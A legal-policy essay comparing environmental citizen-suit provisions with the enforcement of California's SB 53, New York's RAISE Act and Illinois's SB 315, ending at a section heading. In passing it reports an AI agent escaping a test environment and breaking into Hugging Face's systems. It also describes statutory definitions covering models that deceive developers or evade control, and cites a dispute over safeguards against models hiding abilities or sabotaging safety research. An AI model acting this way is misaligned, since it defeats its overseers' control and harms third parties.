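# Environmental citizen-suit rules as models for frontier AI laws

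## What a citizen suit is, and who enforces frontier AI laws now

A citizen suit is a lawsuit in which a private person enforces a regulatory statute against someone who has broken it. The plaintiff asks a court to order compliance or impose a civil penalty, which the violator pays to the government. The plaintiff does not claim damages. Congress introduced citizen suits in the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments, and nearly every later federal environmental statute contains a version of them. A resident or conservation group can therefore sue a polluter when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state have not.

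Frontier AI laws are much newer than the environmental statutes: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all date from 2025 and 2026. They require the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. Public officials are responsible for enforcing all three laws. Whether private people should help enforce them is partly a question of drafting, because the environmental statutes limit citizens' right to sue, and courts have spent decades interpreting those limits. It has also been a constitutional question since 2026, when xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and the US Justice Department challenged citizen suits in court.

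### Lawsuits that resemble it

If a factory's solvents poison a well, the well's owner can sue for damages to compensate her for the harm. A citizen suit requires no financial loss, and winning brings the plaintiff no compensation. The plaintiff must still have standing, which in federal court requires an injury that the defendant caused and the court can redress, but having to breathe the air or use the water that the defendant pollutes can be enough. In *Private Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws Part I*, Miller (1983), a former head of the EPA's enforcement program, saw the plaintiff's purpose as the real novelty. Private people had long enforced federal statutes, for instance through antitrust suits for treble damages, but they did so to recover their own losses. The citizen plaintiff was to vindicate the rights of "the community at large".

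A qui tam suit looks more like a citizen suit, since a private person also sues over a wrong done to the public. The best-known qui tam law is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government. A qui tam plaintiff sues in the government's name and takes a share of what the government recovers, while a citizen who sues under the environmental statutes does so "on his own behalf" and takes no share. EPA's *Civil action attorney and court fees, awarding of fines* states that any penalty in a federal suit over an unfiled chemical-release report must go to the US Treasury, and that the person who sued can be awarded litigation costs at most.

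The environmental statutes also let private people sue the regulator. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen may sue the EPA Administrator for failing to perform a duty that "is not discretionary", such as issuing a rule by a date that Congress fixed. Lawyers often call this a citizen suit too, though the remedy is an order to the agency. Miller considered these cases the most celebrated use of the provisions, because they forced EPA to issue limits on water pollution and standards for toxic air pollutants. Such a suit would do little under SB 53, because California's Office of Emergency Services has only a few mandatory tasks, such as setting up a channel for incident reports and publishing an annual summary, and the Act does not oblige the Attorney General to bring any particular case. The narrower meaning of "citizen suit", a suit against the violator, is the relevant one for AI laws.

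The last kind of suit is the whistleblower's retaliation claim, in which an employee fired for reporting a violation sues over her own treatment. A separate section of the Clean Water Act gives the employee thirty days to apply to the Secretary of Labor, who can order reinstatement. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains a stronger version for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can sue in court, which may award attorney's fees if they win. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This is the only private lawsuit that SB 53 itself provides for. Winning it protects the employee but does not require the developer to run a safety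 test that she reported it had skipped.

### Why Congress created it

Enforcement procedures under federal pollution law in the 1960s were, in Miller's description, cumbersome and ineffective. Congress responded in 1970 by giving the government stronger powers and creating the citizen suit for cases where officials lacked the will or the resources to act. A citizen's threat to sue was meant to prompt the agency to enforce the law, and the citizen's own case was the fallback if the agency did not act.

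The proposal met resistance, though few members of Congress wanted to be seen opposing an environmental measure that year. Critics worried that it would crowd the courts and tried to send it to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Supporters first presented it as a remedy for an administration they distrusted, then argued instead that no agency would ever have enough staff to pursue every violation. The resulting text was a compromise, which helps explain several of its limits. Citizens could sue only after warning the regulators and giving them a chance to act first. They could seek redress for the violation but not for the damage it caused. Courts could award legal fees to either side, which made suits affordable but discouraged frivolous ones.

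Congress then copied the provision into every new federal environmental statute of the decade except the pesticide law. According to Miller, the pesticide law was the exception because the more conservative Agriculture Committees handled it, while the committees that had written the Clean Air Act handled the rest.

Incomplete early records of court filings showed 46 citizen suits under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act over three years, about one for every six cases that EPA brought in its active period. By 1983, when EPA was bringing few cases, Miller judged that citizen suits had become the main way of enforcing the Clean Water Act in federal court. He also suspected that many violators complied after a warning letter, without any suit, but he acknowledged that nobody had yet done the research to show it. Two years later, a Senate committee was more confident. It called citizen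 suits "a proven enforcement tool" that had produced significant gains in compliance, in a passage that the practice guide *Citizen Suits* reproduces. Since the committee was assessing a mechanism that Congress had created, its verdict is better evidence of what Congress wanted from citizen suits than of how well they worked.

### Three statutes to copy from

Section 505 of the Clean Water Act (*Citizen suits* in the U.S. Code) allows "any citizen" to sue a person "alleged to be in violation" of an effluent standard or limitation, or of an official order about one. A "citizen" here is any person, regardless of nationality, with an interest that the violation harms or may harm. An "effluent standard or limitation" includes the conditions of an individual discharge permit, so a citizen can sue to enforce the terms written for a particular plant. Under SB 53, a frontier AI framework (the document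 in which a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk) also contains duties particular to one company, but the developer writes the framework itself, whereas a public agency writes the discharge permit.

Section 304 of the Clean Air Act was the first environmental citizen-suit provision and the model for the others. It now lets "any person" sue over a breach of an emission standard or limitation, and the court may both enforce the standard and impose civil penalties. Congress added the power to impose penalties in 1990. For the twenty years before that, a citizen who won could get an order to comply but no penalties, even though the Clean Water Act had allowed both since 1972. So a legislature can give private people only part of the enforcement power.

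The statute closest in kind to SB 53 is the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, or EPCRA. It is a disclosure law. It makes facilities that handle dangerous chemicals tell the authorities, and through them the public, what they store and release, and its section 326 allows any person to sue the owner or operator of a facility over missing paperwork. The list in the U.S. Code is specific:

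- a written follow-up notice after an emergency release
- safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals, or a list of those chemicals
- an annual inventory form
- a toxic chemical release form

Private citizens cannot enforce a duty that is missing from this list. In EPA's example, a waste treatment plant releases chlorine, fails to give the immediate notification the Act requires, and then refuses to send the written follow-up. "Any person" may sue over the follow-up but not over the immediate notification. Congress also gave state and local governments a separate list, which overlaps with the citizens' list but includes information that private citizens cannot sue for. The drafters of an AI law could likewise decide, duty by duty, who may sue.

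EPCRA, like SB 53, also lets a company keep some information secret. EPCRA sets a $25,000 penalty for a frivolous trade-secret claim, while SB 53 requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. The documents the two laws collect are less alike. Anyone can see an empty box on an EPCRA chemical inventory form, but an SB 53 framework is a narrative document, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a paragraph in it satisfies the law.

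Five features recur across the three statutes, with differences of wording that turn out to matter a good deal:

- **Notice and delay:** the plaintiff must tell the violator and the government of the alleged violation and then wait, normally for 60 days, before suing.
- **Diligent-prosecution bar:** a citizen may not sue when the government has begun, and is seriously pursuing, its own case over the same violation.
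- **Wholly past violations:** a citizen may sue over a continuing violation, one that still exists or recurs intermittently on the day of filing, but generally not over one that has ended and is unlikely to recur, which is how the Supreme Court read the Clean Water Act in *Gwaltney* (1987).
- **Penalties to the treasury:** the violator pays any civil penalty to the government, and the plaintiff keeps none of it.
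- **Fee shifting:** the court may order the losing side to pay the winner's lawyers and experts.

Miller complained that Congress tended to copy section 304, the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision, into other statutes with only cursory changes. As a result, citizens could enforce more of the federal hazardous-waste law than EPA could, and the notice period under the Safe Drinking Water Act was too short for EPA to take its own enforcement action before the citizen filed. An AI statute differs from the Clean Air Act more than either of those laws did.

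### What SB 53 requires, and who may sue

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The Act applies to frontier developers, meaning those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act targets "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

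The California Legislature imposed six duties that bear on enforcement:

1. **Publish and update a framework.** A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework and post it on its website. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights (the trained parameters of the model) and how it manages risk from its own internal use of models. The developer must review it at least once a year and, after any material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.
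2. **Follow the framework.** The developer must implement and comply with what it has written. A promise that began as company policy becomes a legal duty by this route.
3. **Publish a transparency report.** This is due before or at the moment of deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, of the part that outside evaluators played, and of other steps it took under its framework.
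4. **Send internal-use risk summaries to the state.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it notifies in writing, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company.
5. **Report critical safety incidents.** The developer has 15 days from discovery to report to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that does so, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In that last case nobody need have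 been hurt.
6. **Make no false statements.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework either. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

An outsider could check some of these duties by looking at whether the framework and the transparency report are on the developer's website. They could not check duties 4 and 5 this way, because the reports those duties require are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymized totals. For duty 2, an outsider can read the developer's promise but usually can't see whether the developer keeps it.

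Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and the state can recover it only in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General". The current code section, California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), keeps both rules. An amendment lowered the cap from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis.

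SB 53's penalty section has three gaps. First, it applies only to large frontier developers, although duties 5 and 6 and the basic part of duty 3 also bind smaller ones, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law without facing this penalty. Second, it has no rule making each day of delay a separate violation. Under EPCRA, each day that a facility fails to file its toxic release form is a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $25,000 in the statutory text, so a 100-day delay exposes the facility to up to $2.5 million. If a court treated a framework that was 100 days late under SB 53 as a single violation, the developer would owe at most $1 million, and that maximum would be the same after a year. Third, the section doesn't provide for an order to comply, which under the environmental statutes is often as valuable to a citizen as the penalty.

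Members of the public have a small role. The Office of Emergency Services must give them a way to report a critical safety incident. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

### New York and Illinois

According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment making those changes on March 27, 2026. The amendment replaced the Act's whole text and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

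The new version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. It includes all six duties, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Where New York's law differs from California's, it is usually stricter. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten subjects. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. It needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

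New York has also created a regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office will receive the incident reports and risk summaries, and it can write rules, including rules that call for further disclosures. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine developers directly only for violating these registration requirements, and only after notice and a hearing. The fine is $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

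New York's Attorney General may sue over violations of the six duties, seeking penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the earlier maximums as $10 million and $30 million. The reduction did not narrow the grounds for a penalty. The codified text, New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), expressly covers a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A developer that breaks a promise in its framework can therefore face a penalty in New York, as in California, even if it has published every required document on its website.

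Illinois's SB 315 adopts New York's penalty amounts, gives enforcement to the state Attorney General and creates no private right of action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting January 1, 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, lists failure to obtain that audit among the violations that carry a penalty.

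### No enacted frontier AI law contains a citizen suit

As of July 2026, none of the three states allowed a private person to enforce its frontier AI law against a developer. This statement covers only enacted laws, and bills pending in other states or in Congress might allow private enforcement.

New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action. California's SB 53 has no comparable disclaimer, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, but it does not create a citizen suit, because only the Attorney General can recover the penalty and the Act offers no other remedy for a breach of its six duties. SB 53 also provides that its duties do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", and a plaintiff with a claim under another California statute might try to use a breach of SB 53 as part of that claim. New York's Act has a similar clause, but its express bar on private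 suits makes the same argument harder.

Adding a citizen suit would therefore require different amendments in different states. New York and Illinois would have to repeal a sentence as well as add a new section. California would have to change the word "only" to let citizens seek penalties, but it could perhaps leave that word alone if it let them seek just an order to comply, as the Clean Air Act did until 1990.

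### An invented case

Suppose a fictional company, Northmoor, builds frontier models in California and had revenue of $2 billion last year. In its published framework, Northmoor promises that before it releases any new frontier model, outside specialists will test whether the model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. On March 1, 2027, it releases a new model to customers across the country, including in New York, and so far the model has hurt no one. The transparency report gives the basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but it has no summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment and no note that Northmoor redacted one. The specialists never ran their test because Northmoor moved the release date forward and did not rebook them.

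Northmoor has broken two of the duties listed above. The missing summary breaches duty 3, which anyone can see by comparing the report with the statute. The skipped test breaches duty 2, but this is harder to detect, because an outsider could think Northmoor did the test and failed to write it up. The engineer who was supposed to arrange the test knows it was skipped. She is probably a covered employee, and if she tells the Attorney General, SB 53 protects her from retaliation.

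The two breaches also differ over time. The failure to post a summary continues until Northmoor posts one, which it could do tomorrow. The test was due before March 1, so a test in April might be useful but would not be the one promised in the framework.

California's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each breach, or $2 million in all, which is 0.1 percent of Northmoor's revenue. New York's maximum depends on whether two failures in one release both count as first violations, which the law's text leaves unsettled. If both do, the maximum is also $2 million. If one counts as a later violation, it is $4 million. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could not fine Northmoor for either failure, because it can levy penalties only under the registration scheme.

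A nonprofit group in Sacramento that read the report and noticed the gap could publish what it found and write to the Attorney General. It couldn't use the state's channel for public reports, because that channel is for critical safety incidents and neither breach is one. If Northmoor were a chemical plant that had failed to file its toxic release form, the group could send a notice under EPCRA, wait 60 days and sue in federal court, provided it had standing. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, nobody else can bring the case if both attorneys general decide they have more urgent work.

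## Notice to the violator and the government, and the waiting period

The Sacramento group would have to send a notice letter and wait 60 days before it could sue a chemical plant over a missing form. The letter is cheap and easy to send, but courts enforce the rule so strictly that one couple lost their case even after a trial judge found that they had proved the violation. The rule would be harder to apply in an AI law, because SB 53 withholds from the public much of what the letter would need to describe, and 60 days is a long time for a product that its maker may replace within months.

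### Who receives the letter, and when the clock starts

A Clean Water Act notice goes to the EPA Administrator, the state where the alleged violation occurred and the alleged violator. EPA and the state both receive it because either can enforce the Act. If the alleged violator is a corporation, the regulations also require a copy to go to its registered agent, the person it has named to accept legal papers in that state. EPA's *Prior Notice of Citizen Suits* (2026) sets out different recipients for other statutes. A citizen suing under the Toxic Substances Control Act notifies only EPA and the alleged violator, while one suing over aircraft noise must also notify the Federal Aviation Administration.

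The regulations also set when the waiting period begins. For a Clean Water Act notice sent by mail, it begins on the postmark date, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), so time in the mail shortens the government's 60 days with the notice. This is one reason EPA proposed, on February 24, 2026, to require electronic notice to the agency under seven statutes. EPA would receive the notice immediately, the electronic date stamp would start the waiting period, and the agency could quickly post the notice on its public website. People who cannot practicably send a notice electronically could still use certified mail if they explained why. EPA accepted comments until March 26.

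Under the proposal, the violator and the state would still receive paper copies. The 60-day wait would also remain, because Congress wrote it into the statutes. Ecological Rights Foundation (2026), an environmental group, strongly supported the change and asked EPA to simplify service further. Plaintiffs have good reason to want a date stamp, since it leaves less room to argue later about whether and when the agency received the letter.

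### What the letter must contain

The Clean Water Act regulation, 40 CFR 135.3, requires enough information for the recipient to identify:

- the specific standard, limitation or order that the violator allegedly broke
- the activity that allegedly broke it
- the person or persons responsible
- the location
- the date or dates

The sender must also give their full name, address and telephone number, and the same details for any lawyer. Under eCFR's *Contents of notice*, the sender does not have to include proof, such as test results or witness statements, or say how much they will seek in penalties.

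### When a citizen need not wait

For some violations, Congress dropped the waiting period, so a citizen can sue as soon as they have notified everyone on the list. The Clean Water Act makes this exception for breaches of its limits on toxic pollutants. The Clean Air Act makes a similar one for violations of certain compliance orders and of emission standards for stationary sources, such as factories and power plants. In 1984, Congress added an exception for hazardous waste violations to the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the federal waste law.

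The exceptions to the waiting period depend on which rule the defendant broke. A judge can usually tell from the complaint whether a case concerns a toxic-pollutant limit, without a hearing on how dangerous the discharge is.

### The Hallstroms' missing letters

Olaf and Mary Hallstrom owned a dairy farm next to a landfill run by Tillamook County, Oregon. In April 1981 they wrote to tell the county that the landfill violated RCRA standards and that they intended to sue. They filed their complaint in April 1982, after waiting much longer than the law required. They had not written to EPA or to Oregon's Department of Environmental Quality.

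The county pointed this out on March 1, 1983, and the Hallstroms notified both agencies the next day. The trial judge thought this cured the defect. The agencies now had 60 days to act, and neither had shown any interest in doing so. After a trial, the judge held that the county had violated RCRA and ordered it to remedy the violation.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended the case by seven votes to two in *Hallstrom et ux. v. Tillamook County* (1989). Justice O'Connor's majority opinion rested on the words of the statute, which forbid a citizen to "commence" an action until 60 days after notice. A plaintiff commences an action by filing a complaint, so a judge cannot accept an early complaint and then pause the case for 60 days, even if the pause would serve the same purpose. Congress had made exceptions elsewhere in RCRA, and the Court would not add one. The Court also did not excuse the Hallstroms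 as laypeople, because trained lawyers generally file these suits. Their lawyer admitted that he had known about the rule and had forgotten to notify the agencies.

According to the majority, the notice rule was meant to give the government a chance to enforce the law itself, often through an administrative order that needs no court, and to give the violator a chance to comply. The Hallstroms argued that the violator could also use the time to do more damage. They cited a Rhode Island case in which the Army Corps of Engineers had violated three environmental statutes to award a dredging contract before citizens could sue. The Court accepted that serious harm could occur during the wait but attributed this to the balance Congress had struck.

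Justice Marshall agreed in dissent that notice was mandatory, but he pointed out that the statute did not specify what should happen to a plaintiff who failed to give it. In an earlier age-discrimination case involving similar wording, the Court had told judges to suspend the suit and resume it after the waiting period. When the case was before the court of appeals, Judge Pregerson had written in *Olaf A. Hallstrom and Mary E. Hallstrom v. Tillamook County* that dismissal put form over substance because the agencies had received written notice more than two years before the trial.

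The dissenters have the better argument about purpose, since EPA and Oregon had ample time to take over the case and did not. The majority's rule is easier to apply, because no judge has to decide whether a particular mistake did any harm. It also reaches well beyond RCRA, since the opinion lists 16 other federal statutes with similar notice provisions, including EPCRA.

The Court said that the Hallstroms could send the missing notice letters and file again. But refiling may not help if the violator has stopped in the meantime, since a citizen generally cannot sue over a wholly past violation. A legislature can avoid this problem with one sentence requiring judges to suspend a premature suit instead of dismissing it. *Hallstrom* does not prevent this, because the decision interprets the statute Congress wrote.

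### How specific is specific enough

Defendants often challenge the contents of the notice letter, and the federal appeals courts disagree about how much detail it needs. *Public Interest Research Group of N.J. v. Hercules, Inc* (1995), Environmental Law Reporter's summary of a Third Circuit decision, describes a suit by citizen groups against a chemical company over discharges between 1985 and 1989. The groups kept revising their list of violations until September 1992. The court held that their letter gave the company enough information to identify violations that the letter had not listed. On this view, a company that investigates one excessive discharge will find others of the same kind in its own records.

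The Second Circuit was stricter in *Catskill Mountains Chapter of Trout Unlimited v. City of New York* (2001). An anglers' group had complained in its letter about suspended solids in water that the city released into a trout stream. The court would not let the group also sue over the water's temperature, because a letter must identify each pollutant. This approach also has a practical justification, because an official deciding whether to intervene needs to know what the case will be about, and the violator needs to know what to fix.

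Frantz Ward's *Citizen Suits Surge Amid Regulatory Rollbacks* advises companies to check every notice letter for defects, because courts "routinely dismiss" cases over vague ones. It cites the 2025 and 2026 decisions in *Baykeeper v. City of Sunnyvale* as recent examples of courts demanding clarity. The firm doesn't say how many cases were dismissed, and it is writing for potential defendants, but its advice shows how they will respond to a letter. A careful plaintiff will draft the letter to satisfy the stricter court.

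### Why water plaintiffs can be specific

Water plaintiffs can meet the strict standard because polluters supply the details it requires. A discharge permit typically sets numerical limits on daily and monthly averages and requires the permit holder to measure its own discharges. The permit holder must report the results in discharge monitoring reports, which are generally public and which courts generally admit as evidence of violations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Simkins Industries, Inc. v. Sierra Club*. A citizen can compare the reported numbers with the limits and list the pollutant, date and size of any excess in the notice letter.

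Outsiders can also see when a company doesn't file its reports. Simkins ran a paper mill in Maryland. On August 31, 1984, the Sierra Club notified the company, EPA and the state that Simkins had failed to file its required reports over 32 months. It didn't need to know what was in the mill's wastewater to write this letter. The Sierra Club sued 61 days later. It had alleged in the letter that Simkins "has violated and continues to violate" its permit, and the court of appeals later relied on that wording to find that it had alleged a continuing violation. The trial court imposed a penalty of $977,000, or $1,000 for each of 977 days.

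Stormwater permits offer a closer comparison with SB 53. Rain washes oil, metal and dirt off an industrial yard by many routes, which makes numerical limits harder to set than for a single pipe. The permits therefore require the operator to write a stormwater pollution prevention plan for its site and carry it out. In the plan, the operator might commit to covering scrap piles or sweeping a loading area every week. An operator that ignores its plan violates its permit, and citizens can sue to enforce "any term or condition of an approved permit" (*Friends of the Earth v. Gaston Copper*, 2011).

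Like the stormwater rules, SB 53 requires a company to write its own plan, in this case a frontier AI framework, and then follow it. Environmental law already lets private people enforce commitments that a company wrote for itself. But evidence is easier to get in the stormwater case, because a neighbor can photograph an uncovered scrap pile from the road or sample the water running off the site. People outside an AI company have no similar way to show that it skipped a test.

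### What an outsider could put in an SB 53 notice

SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The state's anonymized totals are first due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. They would not help a citizen write a notice, because they will not identify the developer.

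The table applies the Clean Water Act's requirements for a notice to each of SB 53's six duties.

| Duty | What an outsider can see | What a notice could state |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and update a framework | The developer's website | The missing subject and the date of the check |
| Follow the framework | The promise, but seldom the conduct | The breach, if the developer or an employee has disclosed it |
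| Publish a transparency report | The website and the release date | The missing item and the day it was due |
| Send internal-use summaries to the state | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Report critical safety incidents | The incident, if it becomes news, but not the report | The incident, but not the day the developer discovered it |
| Make no false statements | The statement | The words and their date; evidence that they are false usually sits inside the company |

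The easiest date to give in a notice is that of a release, because companies usually announce a release the day it happens. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The deadline for an incident report runs from the day the company discovers the incident, so an outsider who learns about the incident may still not know whether the report is late.

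A legislature that wanted citizens to enforce the reporting duties would have to make some information about the reports public. It could publish a list of which developers had filed their quarterly summaries, and when, while keeping the contents secret. A citizen could then spot a missing summary as easily as the Sierra Club spotted the mill's missing reports. A public list of incident reports would be riskier, because just knowing that a company had filed one could alert an attacker to a weakness.

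### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

One public allegation of an SB 53 breach shows how much an outsider can establish from published documents. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described it as the first launch the company was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was treating it as "High" as a precaution.

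The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group argued that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

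OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

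This allegation would be an adequate notice even under the strict standard, because it identifies the promise, the conduct, the company, the model and the date. It is much less certain that the claim would win in court, since the outcome would depend on how to read a sentence OpenAI wrote and on tests OpenAI ran. The Midas Project could be so specific only because OpenAI had published both its classification of the model and its reason for omitting the safeguards. If citizens could sue based on such disclosures, developers would have a reason to write vaguer ones.

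California's Attorney General neither confirmed nor denied an investigation. Under the current law, the group can only wait. If SB 53 had included a 60-day notice rule, a letter sent on February 10 would have allowed the group to sue from April 11, unless the state had filed its own case first.

### Who should receive an AI notice

In California, notice would have to go to the developer and the Attorney General. The Attorney General is the only official who can sue, so leaving that office out would defeat the purpose of the rule. The Office of Emergency Services should also get a copy. It can't sue, but it holds the confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries, and could check a citizen's allegation against documents the citizen will never see. The incident section of SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, already allows the office to pass incident reports to "appropriate state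 agencies".

In New York the notice should go to the developer, the Attorney General and the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Because that office can write rules, it could do more during the waiting period than its Californian counterpart. A group that believed one release broke both states' laws would need to send a notice under each law, since neither attorney general can enforce the other state's statute.

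Each additional required recipient is another one a plaintiff might fail to notify, as the Hallstroms did. The simplest protection is a single electronic address in each state. The state would have to forward the letter to the other office, and a date stamp would start the waiting period for everyone. EPA's proposal does part of this, but a new statute could go further because it has no paper system to preserve.

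### How long the wait should be

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California, or 24 hours in an emergency, and within 72 hours in New York. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would also have set a 72-hour deadline, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These deadlines are much shorter than a 60-day wait before a citizen suit, but they are meant to inform officials quickly, while the wait gives officials time to act, so a drafter should not simply reuse the same numbers. The difference is still awkward, because a citizen who managed to learn that a developer had missed the 24-hour deadline would have to wait sixty times as long before suing.

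Models also change quickly. By July 2026, about five months after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable unreleased model. A 60-day wait would have taken up more than a third of that time before anyone could sue over the February release. The delay matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights, because a later court order cannot retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

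The regulator's need for time, by contrast, favors a longer waiting period. Miller complained that the 60-day period under the Safe Drinking Water Act gave EPA too little time. Recent events suggest that AI officials can react quickly but may need longer to build a case. On August 3, 2026, fifteen state attorneys general, not including those of California and New York, wrote to OpenAI about an incident in July, when an agent running on its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They demanded that OpenAI stop a type of cybersecurity evaluation and preserve eleven categories of documents (Iowa Attorney General 2026). They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, and mentioned consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. So within weeks of a widely reported incident, officials had made demands but were still securing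 the evidence. They would probably move more slowly on a complaint about one paragraph in a framework.

These considerations support different waiting periods for different duties. Thirty days should be enough when a required document is missing from a website, because an official can confirm the gap in an afternoon and a developer that has already done the assessment can publish a summary just as fast. Sixty days is reasonable for an alleged breach of the framework or a false statement, because the Attorney General will need internal records and the developer may have to run a test that takes weeks.

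An exception for imminent danger is hard to write. If it used SB 53's phrase, "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", a plaintiff would have to show on the first day that the danger was imminent, usually without access to the model or the company's tests. If the judge disagreed, the plaintiff would have sued too early, and under a rule like *Hallstrom* the court would dismiss the case. Tying the exception to a type of violation, as environmental laws do, would be more reliable. For example, a legislature could allow an immediate suit when a large frontier developer deploys a new model without publishing any summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment, because anyone can check whether a summary was published. The citizen would still have to notify the state, and the state could still bring its own case.

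Either exception would achieve little while SB 53 does not provide for court orders requiring developers to comply, because seeking a penalty two months sooner would not protect anyone from a dangerous model. A legislature that creates an exception for urgent cases should also let the court order the developer to comply.

### A notice for the invented case

Suppose California has added a citizen-suit section to SB 53 with an ordinary 60-day wait. The Sacramento group has read Northmoor's framework and its transparency report, and knows nothing about the engineer. Its letter might read:

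> April 5, 2027
>
> To Northmoor's chief executive and registered agent, the Attorney General of California, and the Office of Emergency Services:
>
> We intend to sue Northmoor under the citizen-suit section of SB 53 on or after June 4, 2027.
>
> *Missing summary.* A large frontier developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and their results, in the transparency report for a new frontier model. Northmoor deployed its new model on March 1, 2027. The report on its website had no such summary on that date and has none today. It does not indicate that Northmoor redacted one. Northmoor has violated this duty since March 1 and continues to violate it.
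>
> *Outside test.* Northmoor promises in its framework that, before it releases any new frontier model, outside specialists will test whether the model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The transparency report mentions no such test. We believe that Northmoor released the model on March 1 without it, and so failed to follow its framework. If the specialists did run the test, Northmoor has failed to summarize their role, as SB 53 also requires.
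>
> Our name, address and telephone number, and those of our lawyer, appear below.

The letter includes everything the Clean Water Act regulation requires except location, which means little for a model that people use everywhere. The model's release and the company's web page identify the violation better than a street address would.

The allegation about the summary should satisfy any court, since the group can point to the duty, the gap and the date. The allegation about the test is an inference. It names one promise and one release, so Northmoor knows which records to look for, but the company could answer that it ran the test but left it out of the report, so the letter pleads that alternative too. If the letter accused Northmoor only of "failing to follow its framework", the company and the state would have to guess which of the framework's promises it meant.

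With a 30-day wait for missing documents, the group could sue over the summary from May 5 and over the test from June 4. It might prefer to wait until June and file both claims together. In the meantime, the Attorney General can ask Northmoor for the specialists' report. If the engineer talks to the Attorney General's office, the office may learn that no such report exists.

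## When government action blocks the suit

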